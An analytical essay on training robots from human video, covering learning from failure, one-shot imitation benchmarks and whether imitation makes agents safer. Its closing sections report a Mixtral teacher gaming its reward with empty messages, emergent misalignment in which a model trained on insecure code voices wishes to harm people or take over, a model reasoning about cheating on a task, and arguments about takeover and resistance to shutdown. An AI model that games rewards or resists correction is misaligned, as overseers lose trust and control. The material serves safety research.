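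The method works best for small deviations. Two people sorted 37 failed attempts by how far the robot had strayed. All 14 small deviations produced usable training examples, but only 10 of the 15 larger ones did, because the system often couldn't find a similar successful moment. In the other eight attempts, the robot had changed the scene so much that it could no longer complete the task. The models still produced corrections for three of those eight, and such examples made up about 7% of all the corrections used in training.

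So the robot produced the failures itself, and human video helped it judge what to do about them. If this holds for harder tasks, the shortage of failures in video matters much less than it first appears, as long as the robot's failures are tolerable.

### Where language models learned to backtrack

Web text also leaves out most failed attempts, yet current language models often abandon an approach and try another. Pretraining and reinforcement learning both seem to have contributed to this ability.

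In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text for backtracking and checking. Both were infrequent, even though people might be expected to show their work in mathematics.

The group also used the same reinforcement learning to train two pretrained models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but after training Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. Qwen already checked its work and backtracked before the training, while Llama hardly did either.

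Gandhi and colleagues then pretrained Llama on 8.3 million more tokens from mathematical web pages chosen for backtracking and similar habits, which another model had rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. A control version, which trained on pages with little of this behaviour, improved much less. In another test, examples of backtracking that ended in wrong answers helped Llama as much as examples that ended in right ones, so the backtracking itself seems to have mattered more than correct solutions.

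Other studies find traces of the habit in ordinary pretrained models. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that a small pretrained Qwen model reconsidered its reasoning in 0.6% of answers to mathematics problems. When they gave it the start of a reasoning model's answer, up to the point where that model had stopped to reconsider, the pretrained model also reconsidered in 18.6% of cases. A version trained on a reasoning model's answers reconsidered almost every time.

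Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested saved versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, from different points in its pretraining. The researchers gave each version a piece of faulty reasoning followed by the word "Wait," and checked whether it still reached the right answer. Later versions did better. The models were worse at correcting their own mistakes than ones the researchers had planted.

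Later training builds on these traces. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in a pretrained Llama model that causes backtracking when added to a version trained to reason, but not when added to the original model. The later training apparently gave an existing pattern a new use. *SRPO* (2025) reports that checking and backtracking were rare early in reinforcement learning and became more common later. But in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reinforcement learning didn't increase backtracking in a model that already backtracked often. It shifted the backtracking towards problems that the model could solve.

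Developers can also add the missing mistakes to the training data. *LogicTrack* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which language models reasoned better after training on text with errors followed immediately by corrections. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a model explores possible solutions, and its dead ends become training examples of when to backtrack.

This is encouraging for video pretraining, because it suggests that a few recoveries in the data may be enough for later practice to build on. It also suggests that developers should look for fumbles in their footage and keep them. Researchers could test how much the recoveries matter with an experiment like the one on Llama. They would pretrain two robot models on equal amounts of video, with the recoveries removed from one model's video, and then give both models the same practice.

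Practice is much easier for a language model, however. A program can check the model's answers to thousands of sums in the time a person takes to reset one kitchen table for a robot. The model can also start again after a wrong line of reasoning, because the problem hasn't changed. The robot couldn't start again in about a fifth of the failures that Chen and colleagues sorted. Computer agents are closer to language models, since they can undo most edits and practise on copies of a machine, but some of their actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

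## Intentions, instructions and learning from a single example

A robot needs information about its goal to detect that it has failed. In the experiments on learning from failure, people supplied this information by labelling each attempt as a success or a failure. A model that learns from video has to infer the goal from the movement, and the same movement can serve several goals.

### Four seconds of juice

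Suppose someone pours juice into an empty 250 ml glass for four seconds, at 50 ml a second. A robot must then do the same job with a glass that already holds 180 ml. If it copies the movement, it adds 200 ml and spills 130 ml. If it copies the result, a glass with 200 ml in it, it adds 20 ml. But the person may have been measuring out 200 ml for a recipe, in which case the robot should fetch an empty glass.

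For any possible aim g, the probability of that aim given the clip is

P(g | clip) ∝ P(clip | g) P(g).

The clip is equally likely whether the person was filling the glass or measuring, so watching it doesn't change the odds of either. A second clip helps only if the situation is different. For example, someone who starts with a half-full glass and stops at the same level as before is probably not measuring. With a single clip, a robot depends on what it learned in earlier training about why people pour juice.

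### Where the purpose comes from

Captions are the most common remedy, and Jang's plan relies on them. "Tips the carton for four seconds", "fills the glass" and "makes breakfast" could all describe the juice clip accurately, but only the second specifies when a robot should stop. A language model wrote the captions for most of the human video that Ma and colleagues used in Open-HumanWAM. A captioning model faces the same ambiguity as the robot, but can partly resolve it using what it learned from text about people and juice. Narration is more reliable because the person pouring knows why they are doing it, but it also relies on language.

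A goal image shows the result someone wants, which seems to avoid the need for words. HumanWAM-Goal, a model from the same group, learned to use goal images without anyone labelling them, because its training used later frames from the same recording as goals. Most were two to eight seconds ahead, and others came from the end of a step or of the whole recording. A picture of a glass holding 200 ml would serve as an instruction to the robot to add 20 ml.

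Goal images work less well when a task barely changes the scene. A bell, for example, looks the same before and after someone rings it. HumanWAM-Goal still rang a bell in seven of ten attempts and shook a bottle in nine of ten, but it also accepts written instructions, which may have conveyed the goal. Language also played a large part in the goal images used to train the model further for simulated tasks, since an image generator produced 80% of them from written instructions and a ChatGPT model checked them.

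A success should count as evidence for video pretraining only to the extent that it can be achieved without language. Microsoft researchers have shown that some success is possible this way. They trained a model to predict video frames, and it could continue a new clip in the way a demonstration video suggested, such as by moving or grabbing an object. But it produced only video, not motor commands. *SDS*, at the other extreme, uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to turn a single video into a program that scores a four-legged robot's movements. The robot then practises to raise its score. It learned four gaits this way, but GPT-4o interpreted the video and the robot learned the skill through practice, so the result provides little evidence about video pretraining.

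### One demonstration, no retraining

Prompting is a good test of generality because the developer can't adjust the model to each new task. GPT-3 passed this test with modest scores, averaging about 45% on a broad set of language tasks with one example and up to about 65% with around 100. These figures come from *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, in which the robotics company Generalist AI introduced its latest model in August 2026.

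Robots can sometimes follow an instruction for a job nobody taught them. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* quotes a Physical Intelligence researcher who bought a gear set at random, asked the robot to rotate a gear, and found that "it just worked". That is one anecdote, but there are more measurements of how robots learn from demonstrations, including those in Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, also from August. The results use different measures, so the last column of this table isn't a ranking.

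| Model | What it received for a new task | How new the tasks were | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | One video of the task | Missing from its training data | 66% of steps, with human help after failures |
| GEN-1.5 | One recording of 3 to 12 seconds, including actions | Not deliberately put in its training data | 59% success on 10 short tasks |
| HumanWAM-Goal | A picture of the result | No demonstrations of the tasks, but many of similar actions | 30.5% success on 20 tasks |
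| EgoScale | One robot and 100 human demonstrations per object, with retraining | Missing from the joint human and robot training stage | 88% on folding a shirt, 55% on unscrewing bottle caps |

During pretraining of S1, Skild's robot foundation model, the only indication of the task is a demonstration. The demonstration may show a different room, viewpoint or body, so copying it exactly wouldn't work. Skild has raised nearly $1.7 billion since 2023 (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*).

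Skild AI shows S1 potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit, in runs of up to ten minutes. For the plant, the robot was potting within 11 minutes of someone starting to record a first-person video. Skild doesn't say how often S1 completes any of the four tasks.

The 66% is the success rate per step on a separate set of unseen tasks, and Skild doesn't say how many tasks there were. A person corrected each failure so that the later steps could proceed. If each step independently had a 66% chance of success, the robot would finish a ten-step task without help about 1.6% of the time (0.66^10). The real figure is probably higher, because some tasks are easier than others, but it could still be far below 66%.

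One of Skild's videos is similar to the juice example. The demonstrator fills a glass. S1 is then given a glass that is already nearly full, and only tops it up. In another video, the demonstrator drops an egg too early and makes a mess, while S1 does the same step cleanly. Skild concludes that S1 treats a demonstration as "a specification of the goal, not a trajectory to reproduce".

The company's measurements suggest that this is only partly true. Performance dropped little when the objects were moved by up to 30 cm from their demonstrated positions or swapped for similar ones. It fell significantly when the new layout forced the robot to do half its actions with the opposite arm. S1 therefore seems to take a rough plan of movement from the video as well as a goal. The juice video is a single clip that Skild chose to show. A robot that has trained on many pours might stop near the brim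 whatever the demonstration showed.

GEN-1.5's tasks included opening jars, working zips and taking money out of a wallet. Its prompts, recorded by people with hand-held grippers or by the robot itself, contained sensor readings and movements, not just video. Success rose from 59% to 83% after very brief retraining on about 50 demonstrations per task. Generalist AI says that in some cases the robot could also copy someone who did a task with bare hands in front of its cameras, but gives no success rate for this.

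Generalist describes such quick learning as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows". That is probably right, so it's hard to say how new the tasks were. The company didn't deliberately include them in the training data, but that data covers nearly 1.9 million scenes from homes, warehouses, factories and elsewhere.

Ma and colleagues tested HumanWAM-Goal on a robot, giving it ten attempts at each of 20 tasks. It lifted a bottle in each hand in three attempts, but never opened a book or plugged in a cable. In a different test, changing only the goal image made the robot put a bottle in front of a green block or on top of a purple one, though it was unsteady when it released the bottle on the purple block. After further training on particular tasks, it could also follow images that included human hands. This matters for learning from people, but Ma and colleagues show only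 example runs.

EgoScale uses "one-shot" more loosely, since Zheng and colleagues retrained the model for each task. The bottle test used three bottles, so it took three robot demonstrations and 300 human ones. The paper calls the two results success rates, but its appendix describes a score with partial credit. Models failed at both tasks if their training left out either the 20,000 hours of human video or the short stage of matched human and robot recordings, so human video was necessary in this experiment but not sufficient.

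### Paxton's "GPT moment"

In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, from August, Paxton argues that words leave out too much for robots. "Put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes or which way the labels should face, but a video can show both. Paxton thinks a GPT moment essentially means that people who aren't roboticists can use a robot to solve their own problems. He cites S1, GEN-1.5 and work by Rhoda and Ant Group as conclusive evidence that learning from a demonstration in the prompt can scale.

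Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, instead dates robotics' GPT-3 moment to July 2023, when Google took a language model that could also read images and trained it to output robot actions. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* is more pessimistic, and points out that robots still struggle to untangle cables and chop vegetables.

Paxton's description of how people will use robots is plausible, and the S1 and GEN-1.5 results support it. The comparison with GPT is less useful for explaining where the ability comes from. GPT-3 learned to use examples in its prompt just by predicting text. In robots, the ability could come from human video, robot data or the training format.

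### Format, robot data or human video?

The format of the prompt clearly matters. Skild AI trained pairs of models on the same data and computing power, with designs that differed only in how they took in the prompt. One model in each pair got its tasks as videos and the other as written instructions.

| | Written instruction | Video demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, 1,000 hours of training data | 53% | 43% |
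| Unseen tasks, 100,000 hours of training data | 9% | 66% |

The model with written instructions needed retraining on about 380 robot demonstrations to reach 66% on unseen tasks. With 2,000 it reached 86%, so ordinary retraining still works better for anyone who can collect that many.

This is the best evidence so far that a robot can tell what task to do from video, without words. But a full demonstration shows every step, and Skild doesn't say how detailed the written instructions were. It would be fairer to compare the pancake video with a full recipe than with the instruction "make a pancake".

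Paxton says that this ability arises naturally in language models but doesn't seem to in robot models, so developers often have to train for it. Skild did, but Generalist says it didn't, and was surprised that prompting worked. The form of the prompt may explain the difference. GEN-1.5's main prompts contain observations and actions, like its training data, so the model can continue the pattern as GPT-3 continues a list of solved sums. A video of a person contains no robot actions, so a model may need training to translate it into them. *Vid2Robot* (2024), an earlier system that took human videos as prompts, was also trained on human videos and robot recordings together.

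Scale probably matters too. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) used a robot's own recordings as prompts, much as Generalist does, but still introduced a dataset and a training method designed to encourage learning from such prompts.

It is harder to tell how much human video contributes. Skild combines teleoperation, hand-held grippers, first-person video and simulation, but doesn't give the proportions. The groups behind EgoScale and HumanWAM-Goal both tested their models with and without human video while keeping the robot data fixed. EgoScale failed its one-shot tasks without the video, but that test included retraining on each task. HumanWAM-Goal got these results without any training on the test tasks:

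| Training data | Simulated tasks, with an unfamiliar robot | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2,005 hours of robot data | 2.8% | not tested |
| 14,618 hours of robot data | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| The same, plus 45,938 hours of human video | 13.9% | 30.5% |

In simulation, about 12,600 additional hours of robot data helped over three times as much as 45,938 hours of human video. The human video helped more on real robots. When Ma and colleagues made robot data half of every training batch, success on the ten harder real tasks rose from 19% to 27%, but success on the ten easier ones fell from 42% to 31%.

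None of these figures isolates the effect of ordinary web video. Rhoda may come closest, because Paxton says its model learned from human demonstrations after pretraining on years of first-person and third-person video. However, the essay gives no success rates for it.

A general-purpose model can also learn from a demonstration in its prompt. In *RoboICL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra recordings of a robot doing a task, along with a running record of the model's own actions and their results. On three real tasks, Astra's average progress was 14% without a demonstration, 63% with one and 79% with three. The group did not train Astra on robot data, but accounts conflict on whether OpenAI had already done so. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that the benefit of such examples depends on how closely they cover the test tasks.

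Astra's results make it harder to attribute learning from a prompt to training on human video, because a model that had already learned to do this with text might also be able to do it with robot recordings. Skild could test the role of human video directly by retraining S1 without its first-person footage, while keeping the format and amount of data the same. If the new model still learned to pot a plant from one video of a person, the ability would come mostly from the format and the other data.

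## Would agents trained on human video behave like people?

An agent that learns tasks by watching people might also learn their habits, such as slowing down near a child. Some researchers think imitation makes AI easier to predict and therefore safer. The best evidence comes from games, language models and theory, so applying it to agents trained on video takes some guesswork.

### The case for a copycat

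The hopeful argument has three steps:

- A model trained to imitate people mostly does what people would do.
- We have spent our lives around people, so we know roughly what they do and how they go wrong.
- We can therefore foresee an imitator's conduct and mistakes better than those of an agent trained only on reward, which might do anything that scores well.

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, imagines a "copycat" agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The appeal is that such an agent wouldn't plan to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano likes the idea's simplicity but ultimately rejects it.

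In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then accept human extinction. An AI that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training an imitator reduces its differences from people. Cohen and Hutter worry much more about agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible.

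Cohen and Hutter also answer six counterarguments. One is that a planner with its own goal could emerge inside the imitator and behave well during training to avoid being changed. They reply that such a planner would only ever approve the imitator's output, which requires no planning, so training should gradually replace it with something useful. They admit that this reply depends on how the model is built.

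Evidence from games gives some support to the comparison with reward-trained agents. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) notes that reinforcement learning systems that beat champion players also played in unusual ways, which made mixed teams of people and AI far less successful.

However, Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is only about extinction. A robot that couldn't take over the world could still cause less severe harm, such as injuring a pet.

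### Humanlike movement is cheap

"Humanlike" can describe an agent's movements, its choices or its motives. Suppose a robot is carrying a tray of tea down a corridor when a man on crutches comes the other way. If it walks smoothly and doesn't clip the wall, it moves like a person. If it steps aside for him, it also chooses as most people would. Its motive is humanlike only if its reason for stepping aside is something like a person's, such as not wanting him to fall. In people these usually go together, so we infer one from another, but a machine can have one without the others.

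Movement is the easiest behavior to test. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021) adapted Alan Turing's imitation game by having judges watch videos of a character crossing a video game level and say which one moves more like a person. That study's 60 judges could pick out the human players, according to *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022).

Milani and colleagues then built an agent that passed. The two older agents had been rewarded for approaching and reaching a target, with small penalties for taking time and a larger one for falling off the map. They swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes dawdled. The new agent lost points for each of those habits and could turn in smaller steps. The median judge picked out the human 83% of the time against each older agent but 50% of the time against the new one, no better than guessing. All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach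 the target, so skill doesn't explain the difference.

The new agent learned from reward without imitating anyone. A few penalties and extra turning angles were enough to make its movement look human.

Imitating people can also make an agent seem more human. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), 19 judges were more likely to mistake an agent for a person if it built its behaviour from short sequences of human movements. But *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a Turing test measures whether people think behaviour is human, not whether it is intelligent. The test doesn't measure whether the behaviour is predictable either. If a video-trained robot walks like a person, we learn very little about whether it will step aside for a man on crutches, and its walk may make us too confident that it will.

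### Choices, and the cases that a copy could miss

The card game Hanabi allows a more precise comparison of choices. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints. A program can use the hints and the visible cards to calculate the exact probability that a play will fail. People who share conventions read more into a hint than its literal meaning, so their plays fail less often than this calculation predicts.

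*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) calls the difference the convention gap. It was 26 percentage points for people from an online community that teaches its own conventions. For agents trained without human games, it ranged from under 2 points to 22, depending on how much the agents could infer from past moves. The agents with the 22-point gap scored higher on average than the people (24.2 against 18.5), so humanlike play and good play differ here as well.

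Most of the remaining difference came from hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. After a colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for the best agents. Plays that follow such colour or number hints make up only about 4% of human play.

Rare cases like these may be a problem for the first step of the hopeful argument. A model that copied human play perfectly except after such hints would still match people about 96% of the time, so it would score well on most tests of resemblance. In a home, the rare cases include a pan on fire and a stranger at the door. *CogniPlay* (2025) raises a similar concern that models may match human players' moves well and still generalise poorly.

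In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability language models gave to each person's actual answers. Pretrained models nearly always gave those answers more probability than the same models did after post-training, whether it taught them to follow instructions, reason or process images.

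The average effects were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, but they are growing. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other details barely helped it predict that person's answers.

Post-training doesn't have to have this effect. Fine-tuning a model called Centaur on human answers from some of these experiments made it better at predicting people's answers in experiments that weren't in its training data. The improvement, 0.28 standard deviations, was larger than any of the average losses. The effect apparently depends on what the later training rewards.

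*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a much larger difference in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games with several rounds. Across 120 pairs of models, the pretrained version beat the post-trained version at predicting people's choices by nearly ten to one. The post-trained versions did better in one-shot textbook games and in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes models towards what theory recommends, while people who have a history with each other reciprocate and retaliate.

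That finding also counts against the idea that humanlike agents are more predictable. An agent that follows the textbook bargaining strategy is easier to predict than one that holds a grudge from an earlier round. We know people well enough to expect grudges, but often not well enough to predict who will hold one or when.

### Characters learned from text

Language models offer the best evidence that imitation can produce something like a humanlike motive. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, in order to predict text by and about all sorts of people. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, we can often predict what the assistant will do by asking what such a character would do.

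Their most striking evidence is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The only obvious connection is that someone who secretly sabotages your software is more likely to be malicious in other ways. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training didn't have this broad effect. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns acting rather than bullying from playing a bully in a school play.

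Researchers have also found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that strongly controls this misbehaviour. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotes from morally questionable characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control a model's character traits. So the narrow training seems to have strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned from human writing.

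This evidence supports part of the hopeful argument. If Marks and colleagues are right, dangerous behaviour in these models will come from traits we recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. But the evidence also shows that a little training can replace a decent character with a nasty one that is also humanlike.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it strongly dislikes. Although the model was writing the user's words, it gave the coin an 88% chance of landing on the side that led to the task it likes and a 1% chance of landing on the other. The pretrained version had no such bias, so at least some of the preferences from post-training apply outside the assistant's own speech.

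None of these experiments used an agent trained mainly on video. Marks and colleagues think their account could weaken if developers greatly expand post-training, or train models to use senses that people lack or to run machinery in hundreds of factories at once. They also note that developers post-train current assistants to converse, which suits a human character, rather than to move robot arms.

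Video of people may be a less foreign input than factory sensor data. A model that has to predict the next three hours of a woman's day would do better if it could infer whether she is patient, just as a language model does better if it can infer who wrote a page. But today's video models predict a few seconds at a time, which mostly depends on how hands and water move. I expect them to learn much less about character, though this is conjecture. Many of these agents are also trained on text (FDM-1 on over a trillion tokens of transcripts), so if a video-trained agent has a recognisable personality, it may have come from the text.

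### What people look like on camera

In one example from Marks and colleagues, a pretrained Claude model wrote a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he writes a lukewarm reference. The reader learns David's motive from the text, but a video of him writing the reference would show only a man typing a letter.

Deceit is especially hard to see on video, because a good liar looks like an honest person. A model can learn deceptive behavior from video without any label marking it as deceptive. Narration and dialogue supply some of people's reasons, but people don't usually mention the ones that make them look bad.

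Web video also isn't a fair sample of people, or of any one person's life. It probably has far more performances, pranks and stunts than ordinary days do, since people upload what others might watch. First-person recordings avoid this, but the wearer usually knows the camera is there. A factory worker with a camera on her head may be more careful than usual, which might make her a better model for a robot but makes her a worse guide to what people do when they think nobody is watching.

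Even a fair sample would include cruelty. Developers can remove the worst footage, but the model would then know less about what cruelty looks like. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues more generally that a humanlike AI would still need good social motives, and that nobody knows how to write the code that would produce them.

Our expectations of people also depend on facts that don't apply to robots. We expect a cook to be careful with a knife partly because a cook can bleed. We expect people to make more mistakes in the evening, when they're tired. And when one cook makes a stupid mistake, other cooks usually don't make it at the same moment, whereas 10,000 robots running the same model might.

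### A perfect copy of failure

In Christiano's definition of a copycat, the person being copied operates the AI by remote control, so the person and the AI have the same possible actions. Recordings of teleoperated robots fit that definition well, but a film of a woman pouring tea with her own hands doesn't. The safety argument therefore applies better to the robot data that video is supposed to replace than to the video.

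Christiano uses an example to show what goes wrong when a robot's body differs from a person's. A person stacks some blocks in three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and knocking them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does.

A standard measure of how far the robot's behaviour is from the person's is the KL divergence,

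KL(r‖h) = Σ_x r(x) ln(r(x)/h(x)),

where r(x) and h(x) are the probabilities that the robot and the person produce outcome x. If the robot always knocks the blocks over, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3. If it ever stacks them slowly, which the person never does, the divergence is infinite. By this measure, the best imitation is to fail every time. Behaviour cloning favours the same result, because failing is the only thing the person does that the robot can reproduce.

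No developer would accept that robot. They would compare where the blocks ended up and ignore the time taken. But someone would then have to decide which differences from people matter, and there would no longer be a guarantee that the agent never does anything a person wouldn't do. Christiano concludes that we don't even want that guarantee, since we were hoping for slow stacking.

As a fallback, he suggests having the system maximise a score, such as a person's rating of how well it reproduced the intended behaviour. That turns imitation back into a kind of reward training, with some of the problems it was meant to avoid. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he looks for a method that combines the strengths of both, because practical AI systems will probably be very powerful in some respects and worse than people in others, much as today's robots are.

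### How practice changes an imitator

Few agents learn only by imitation. Most developers plan to add practice, because recordings seldom show how a robot can recover from its own mistakes. During practice, an agent is rewarded for results, so it can learn to favor an action people rarely take over a common one if the rare action scores better.

To limit the damage, developers often penalise the agent for moving away from the imitator it started as. If π₀(a) is the probability that the imitator takes action a, r(a) is the reward for it and τ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a single choice is

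π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/τ).

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) covers the version for tasks with many steps.

Suppose a robot earns reward for clearing dirty plates off a table quickly. It can wash them or throw them in the bin, which is faster. People bin good plates once in a million meals. The imitator was trained on a limited number of meals, so it can't rule out binning and assigns it a probability of one in 1,000. The table shows how often the robot uses the bin as the bonus for speed grows. The last column shows the result if the penalty could be based on people's actual behavior instead of the imitator's estimate.

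| Bonus for using the bin, divided by τ | Penalty based on the imitator | Penalty based on real people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 2% | 0.002% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 96% | 2% |

For example, a bonus of 7 multiplies the odds of using the bin by e⁷, or about 1,100, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into slightly better than even. The robot then uses the bin far more often than any person would, though the action isn't new, since the imitator already gave it some probability.

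*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) addresses the gap between the last two columns. If an imitator's probabilities reflect its uncertainty about what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Sampling from the imitator rarely produces those actions, but reward training makes them more likely if they earn more reward.

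Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what people do. One such program always behaves like a person, and another does so until something unprecedented happens, then maximises reward. Both fit all the data from before that event, so no amount of it can distinguish them. If the second program is Δ bits longer, the imitator still assigns it at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability of the first. The agent can therefore switch to maximising reward after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of roughly Δ bits. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and they prove that this happens extremely slowly.

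Real models aren't ideal imitators, so the group also ran an experiment. A copy of Mixtral, an open language model, acted as a teacher and received reward when the student, the original Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. The group capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model for each conversation. With the looser cap, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the scoring model rated as neutral, so the teacher received half the maximum reward every time.

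With the tighter cap of 10, the teacher still used most of the permitted divergence to reach silence, with moderate success. A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was behaving unlike people even though it had stayed close to the imitator.

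They propose a more cautious imitator. It would assign each action the lowest probability given by any plausible explanation of the data, and ask a person for help when this leaves too few options. The plates would then probably be safe, because under at least one plausible explanation, people never bin them. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the caution would limit how far the agent could surpass people.

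Cohen therefore thinks that pure imitators are probably safe from the worst outcomes, but that imitators also trained with rewards may not be. The second claim matters more for video pretraining, because almost everyone in the field intends to add rewards. A robot that practises for years of simulated time has far more chances to find a strange shortcut than one that practises 40 times under supervision.

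An agent can also lose its resemblance to people without any reward training. This can happen if it uses video only to learn a world model and then, as in LeCun's design, searches for the actions with the best predicted result instead of imitating people. Such an agent would learn from videos of people what happens when plates are thrown in the bin without learning people's reluctance to throw them away.

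Standard Intelligence trained FDM-1 to use a computer from recordings of people, but it doesn't claim that this makes its models safe. When it announced its funding, the company wrote that current alignment techniques are "insufficient to predictably and safely steer" a model that can learn as well as a person. The warning is about models that explore and build skills in new environments, where imitation provides the least guidance. It is a belief, not a finding, and it comes from founders who, according to Sequoia Capital, met on a fellowship for students interested in AI alignment. The company has started to study small versions of the problem in controlled environments.

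### Does a safe agent need humanlike motives?

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gave a talk in December 2025 on how humanlike an AI's motives need to be. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with alien drives, and that a superintelligent AI with such drives would take over and create a world worthless to us.

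Carlsmith sees evidence on both sides of the claim about alien drives. Models have learned human concepts from human text, including goodness and badness, and it hasn't been very hard to turn them into reasonable assistants. But he also showed a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, which kept repeating phrases like "they parted illusions" and didn't sound like a person. He finds it plausible that future AIs' motives will be alien in some way.

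He doesn't think disaster follows. An alien mind will behave oddly on some inputs, but those might not be the inputs that matter, and the odd behaviour might not be catastrophic. He compares such a mind to an image classifier. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make, yet classifiers work decently on most new pictures. Similarly, a household robot might stop every time someone says stop, even if it has no humanlike reason for stopping.

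Carlsmith thinks the aim should be an AI that follows instructions safely and doesn't resist correction. He compares an honest person with a "shmonest" one, whose idea of honesty is slightly different, and suggests we could probably live with either. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the essay behind the talk, he accepts that alien motives are a real problem in a system that pursues long-term goals extremely hard. But he says humanlike motives with even minor flaws would also be a problem in such a system, and that nobody should want a human to have unlimited power.

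An audience member objected that powerful AIs will search through huge numbers of options, and that two agents who agree about ordinary situations may disagree completely about the strange options such a search turns up. Carlsmith called this a good reason to worry. He hopes flat refusals, such as never resisting shutdown, will hold up better under search than goals, because the agent only has to reject an action, not maximise anything. That seems right for simple prohibitions, but it is less reassuring for an agent with a long-term goal, which has a reason to look for actions the prohibition doesn't quite cover.

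Humanlike motives could even make some kinds of safety harder to achieve. People don't generally let others shut them down or rewrite their values, and we wouldn't ask them to. Carlsmith points out that a person would find an AI's situation very strange and troubling, and that a humanlike character might react as a person would. An agent trained on millions of hours of people defending themselves, their jobs and their belongings would have seen many examples of such reactions.
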